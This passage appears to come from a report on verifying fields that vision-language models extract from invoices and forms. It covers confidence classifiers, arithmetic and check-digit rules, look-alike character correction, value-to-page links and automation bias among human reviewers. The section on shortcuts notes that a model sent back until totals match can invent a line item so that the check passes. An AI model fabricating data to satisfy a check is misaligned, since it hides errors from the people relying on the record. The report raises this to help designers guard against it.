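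Telling the models to say "I don't know" worked worst because they seldom did so. The VLMs told to mark unreadable text in the Uruguayan archive also seldom did.

Probes need labeled answers, and Yao and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for validation. Like the probes for counting errors, these probes also need access to the model's internal values.

*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem. Gemini 3 Flash extracts the values, then a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, uses the page and the extracted values to mark where each one came from. A classifier uses the small model's internal values and an OCR check to estimate whether each value Gemini extracted is right.

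A classifier trained on about 75,000 labeled fields reached an AUROC of 0.94 on similar documents, but only 0.61 and 0.78 on two new types of form. On one of the new types, 82% of the values that scored 0.90 or more were correct, only slightly above the 77% for all values.

The new forms still contained the information, but in a different pattern. In one test of whether the marked locations were right, a simple model trained on the new forms reached an AUROC of 0.91, while one trained on the original documents did no better than chance. Labeling about 120 fields from each new type of form raised the AUROC for locations from 0.64 to 0.91 on one type and from 0.68 to 0.83 on the other. A company that starts to receive a new form should label some of its fields before relying on old scores.

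### Rules on an invoice

Automatic rules need no training data. Suppose an invoice lists 10 hose clamps at $2.40, 4 hoses at $15.50 and 6 couplings at $8.00. The line totals are $24, $62 and $48, the net total is $134, and 10% tax brings the amount due to $147.40. The software can check this arithmetic, compare dates and quantities with allowed ranges, and look up suppliers and part numbers in a master list.

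It can also test *check digits*. The last digit of an eight-digit barcode number depends on the other seven, so that

$$3d_1 + d_2 + 3d_3 + d_4 + 3d_5 + d_6 + 3d_7 + d_8$$

is a multiple of 10. For the clamps' number, 50123476, the sum is 60. If the model misreads the 1 as a 7, the sum becomes 78 and the number fails. Any single wrong digit makes a number fail, but swapping two neighboring digits that differ by five, such as 2 and 7, does not.

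| Error in the record | Rule that catches it |
|---|---|
| 70 clamps instead of 10 | Quantity times price is $168, but the line total is $24 |
| The couplings are missing | The lines add up to $86, but the net total is $134 |
| An invented line for $10 | The lines add up to $144 |
| One wrong digit in a barcode number | Check digit |
| The year 2062 instead of 2026 | Allowed range |
| A part number that doesn't exist | Master list |
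| The name of another approved supplier | None |
| An invented batch number in the usual format | None |
| 70 clamps, with all the totals changed to fit | None |

In the last row, the record has a line total of $168, a net total of $278, tax of $27.80 and an amount due of $305.80. Everything adds up, and 70 is an ordinary quantity, so the error can be found only by checking the page or the purchase order. A fabricated barcode number has a one-in-ten chance of passing the check-digit test, but it always passes if the model copied it from another line.

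Checking the sum is especially useful because it can expose a dropped line without anyone looking at the page. It works only if the model copies the printed total instead of calculating one from the lines it wrote. It also misses a dropped line for a free item, and it can't be used on the many delivery notes that have no prices. A business could ask its suppliers to print the number of lines and the total number of units, which could be checked instead.

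Two common shortcuts weaken these rules. If software replaces an unknown part number with the closest one on the master list, it may turn an obvious error into a valid number for the wrong part. If software sends a record back to the model until the totals match, the model can satisfy the rule by inventing a line for the missing $48. A record that fails a rule should go to a person, who may find that the supplier's own arithmetic was wrong.

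In the tests by Jin and colleagues, automatic rules added little because the wrong values were well-formed and the documents had no identifiers with check digits. The prompt may also have weakened the arithmetic rule by including the equation that the gross total equals net plus tax, since a model given this equation can write numbers that fit it.

### Checking codes one character at a time

Many part and serial numbers have no check digit, and looking in a dictionary won't show whether "4471-B" should be "4471-8". Khan, Ab Rahman and colleagues (2026) re-examine the image in such cases. In *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters*, they trained a separate classifier for each of 43 pairs of similar characters, such as B and 8 or S and 5.

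An OCR engine first supplies the text and the position of each character. When a character belongs to one of the pairs, the software cuts out its image and passes it to the classifier for that pair. The classifier consists of many decision trees, and the software changes the character only if at least 70% of them vote for the alternative.

The method corrected 765 of 876 look-alike errors (87%) and introduced 18 new ones. Average character accuracy rose from 88.7% to 94.7% for two OCR engines and from about 82% to 91.5% for a third. The paper's figures aren't fully consistent. It attributes the first two engines' identical results to identical errors, but elsewhere counts 59 errors for one and 79 for the other.

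The test used clean, computer-generated strings in ten fonts, so performance on scans and photographs is unknown. The engines also made far more errors before correction than a good reader makes on clean print. With a more accurate reader, there would be fewer errors to fix, but correction could still spoil just as many correct characters, so the net result could be worse.

Khan and colleagues found that 46% of errors were outside the method's scope, including inserted and missing characters and an "rn" read as "m". In some fonts, a capital I, a small l and a 1 look the same, so no classifier can separate them by shape. The method also needs the position of each character, which a VLM's transcript doesn't include. A company could get the positions from an OCR engine and use the classifiers only on codes, perhaps adding 1 and 7 as a pair.

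### Links from values to the page

Some systems link each value to the part of the page it came from. A reviewer can click on a value such as "10" and quickly confirm it or spot a misreading, instead of searching through 40 pages. The link can also reveal a real value entered in the wrong field, if the display shows the row and column headings.

A dropped entry has no link to the page, because the record has no value to click on. Zhang and colleagues, who had people check the links in part of ExtractBench, note that most fields without a marked region were blank on the page. In the record, a dropped value looks the same as one of these correct blanks. To find dropped entries, software could shade every linked region on the page and show the reviewer any text left unshaded.

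Shading works only if the links are right, and many are wrong. In *ExStrucTiny* (2026), a benchmark of document images, models that extracted the correct text didn't reliably locate it on the page. For the model that marked locations best, the overlap between the marked and true regions averaged only 14.4% of the total area they covered. The best model at finding the right page did so 84.3% of the time.

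Harikrishnan and colleagues compared three ways of making links for values that Gemini had extracted. They counted a link as correct if the overlap between the two regions was at least 40% of the total area they covered.

| Share of fields with a correct link | Familiar document types | Shareholder notices | Registration forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the OCR text for the value | 56.5% | 68.6% | 66.5% |
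| Qwen3-VL-4B without extra training | 42.1% | 1.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B trained to locate values | 85.2% | 58.6% | 69.9% |

Training doubled the share of correct links on familiar documents, but a simple text search did better on the shareholder notices because those forms print values exactly as they appear in the record. The search fails when the extractor changes the format, for example from "$1,250.00" to "1250", and it found no match for 688 of the 1,263 fields in one currency column. Short values such as "10" are also a problem because they may appear in a dozen places.

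Harikrishnan and colleagues estimate separate confidence scores for a value and its link, because either can be right when the other is wrong. On familiar documents, 96% of the links that scored 0.90 or more were correct, compared with 67% on the shareholder notices.

Fabricated values were too rare in their data to study, so it is unclear how often a fabricated value gets a convincing link. ExtractBench can't measure this either, because it counts a link as correct only if the value is also correct.

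### People who review a draft

Scores, rules and links all rely on a person to check the doubtful fields. In ordinary inspection, people miss roughly a sixth to a third of errors. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong, adds to this difficulty.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a model's suggestions change people's judgments. They recruited 410 annotators to assign themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism", to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labeled each excerpt. Some annotators worked without help, while others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

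In the main set of 200 excerpts, a majority of the five annotators chose only 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they hadn't seen the suggestions, compared with 81% to 87% when they had. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. With highlighted labels, the share that all five chose rose from 8% to 38%, but this greater agreement was largely because they had all seen the same suggestions.

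Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggested labels, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Annotators who saw suggestions also reported being more confident in their answers, although they did no better on questions that tested whether they understood the task.

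The biggest danger for an audit is that people who see the model's suggestions produce labels that make the model look better. GPT-4's labels had an average $F_1$ of 0.47 against labels from people who had worked without help, and the same GPT-4 labels had 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

These themes are a matter of judgment, and the annotators weren't experts. A reviewer should find it easier to reject a wrong suggestion for a clearly printed quantity, because it has one right answer. Checking an unclear handwritten digit, or a vague field such as "date of first symptoms", is closer to the task in the experiment.

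No published experiment seems to compare correcting a VLM's draft with entering the same form blind. The nearest evidence comes from older trials with typists, in which retyping a form caught far more errors than rereading the typed version. Yi's directory trial also supports blind entry, because a person who saw the page beside two wrong readings of "Taibout" chose one of them.

### When to see the source first

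A reviewer who is measuring the error rate should always see the source first. Otherwise the reviewer will count some of the model's errors as correct, and the company will approve more records than it should.

Reviewers looking for dropped entries should also look at the source before the record. They can count the lines on a delivery note in a few seconds. For a crowded page or a photograph of a shelf, it is safer to list the items in a small area and then compare that list with the record.

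For fields where a wrong value could do serious harm, such as a dose or a bank account number, software can use the link to show the reviewer only the relevant part of the page. The display again has to include the row and column headings. The reviewer can then type the value without seeing the model's, as in the audit plan for delivery forms. This saves most of the time that links save, without suggesting an answer. If the link is wrong, the two values will usually differ, which sends the field to a closer check.

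Reviewers can reasonably start from the draft when errors do little harm, as with the wording of a product description, or when an automatic rule has already detected a problem. If the lines on an invoice add up to $48 less than the total, the reviewer knows to look for a missing line and is unlikely to accept the record unchanged.

A company can compare two review methods on its own forms by planting errors and giving half the forms to reviewers who see the draft and half to people who type from the page. If the first group misses 30% of the errors and the second misses 12%, about 80 planted errors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
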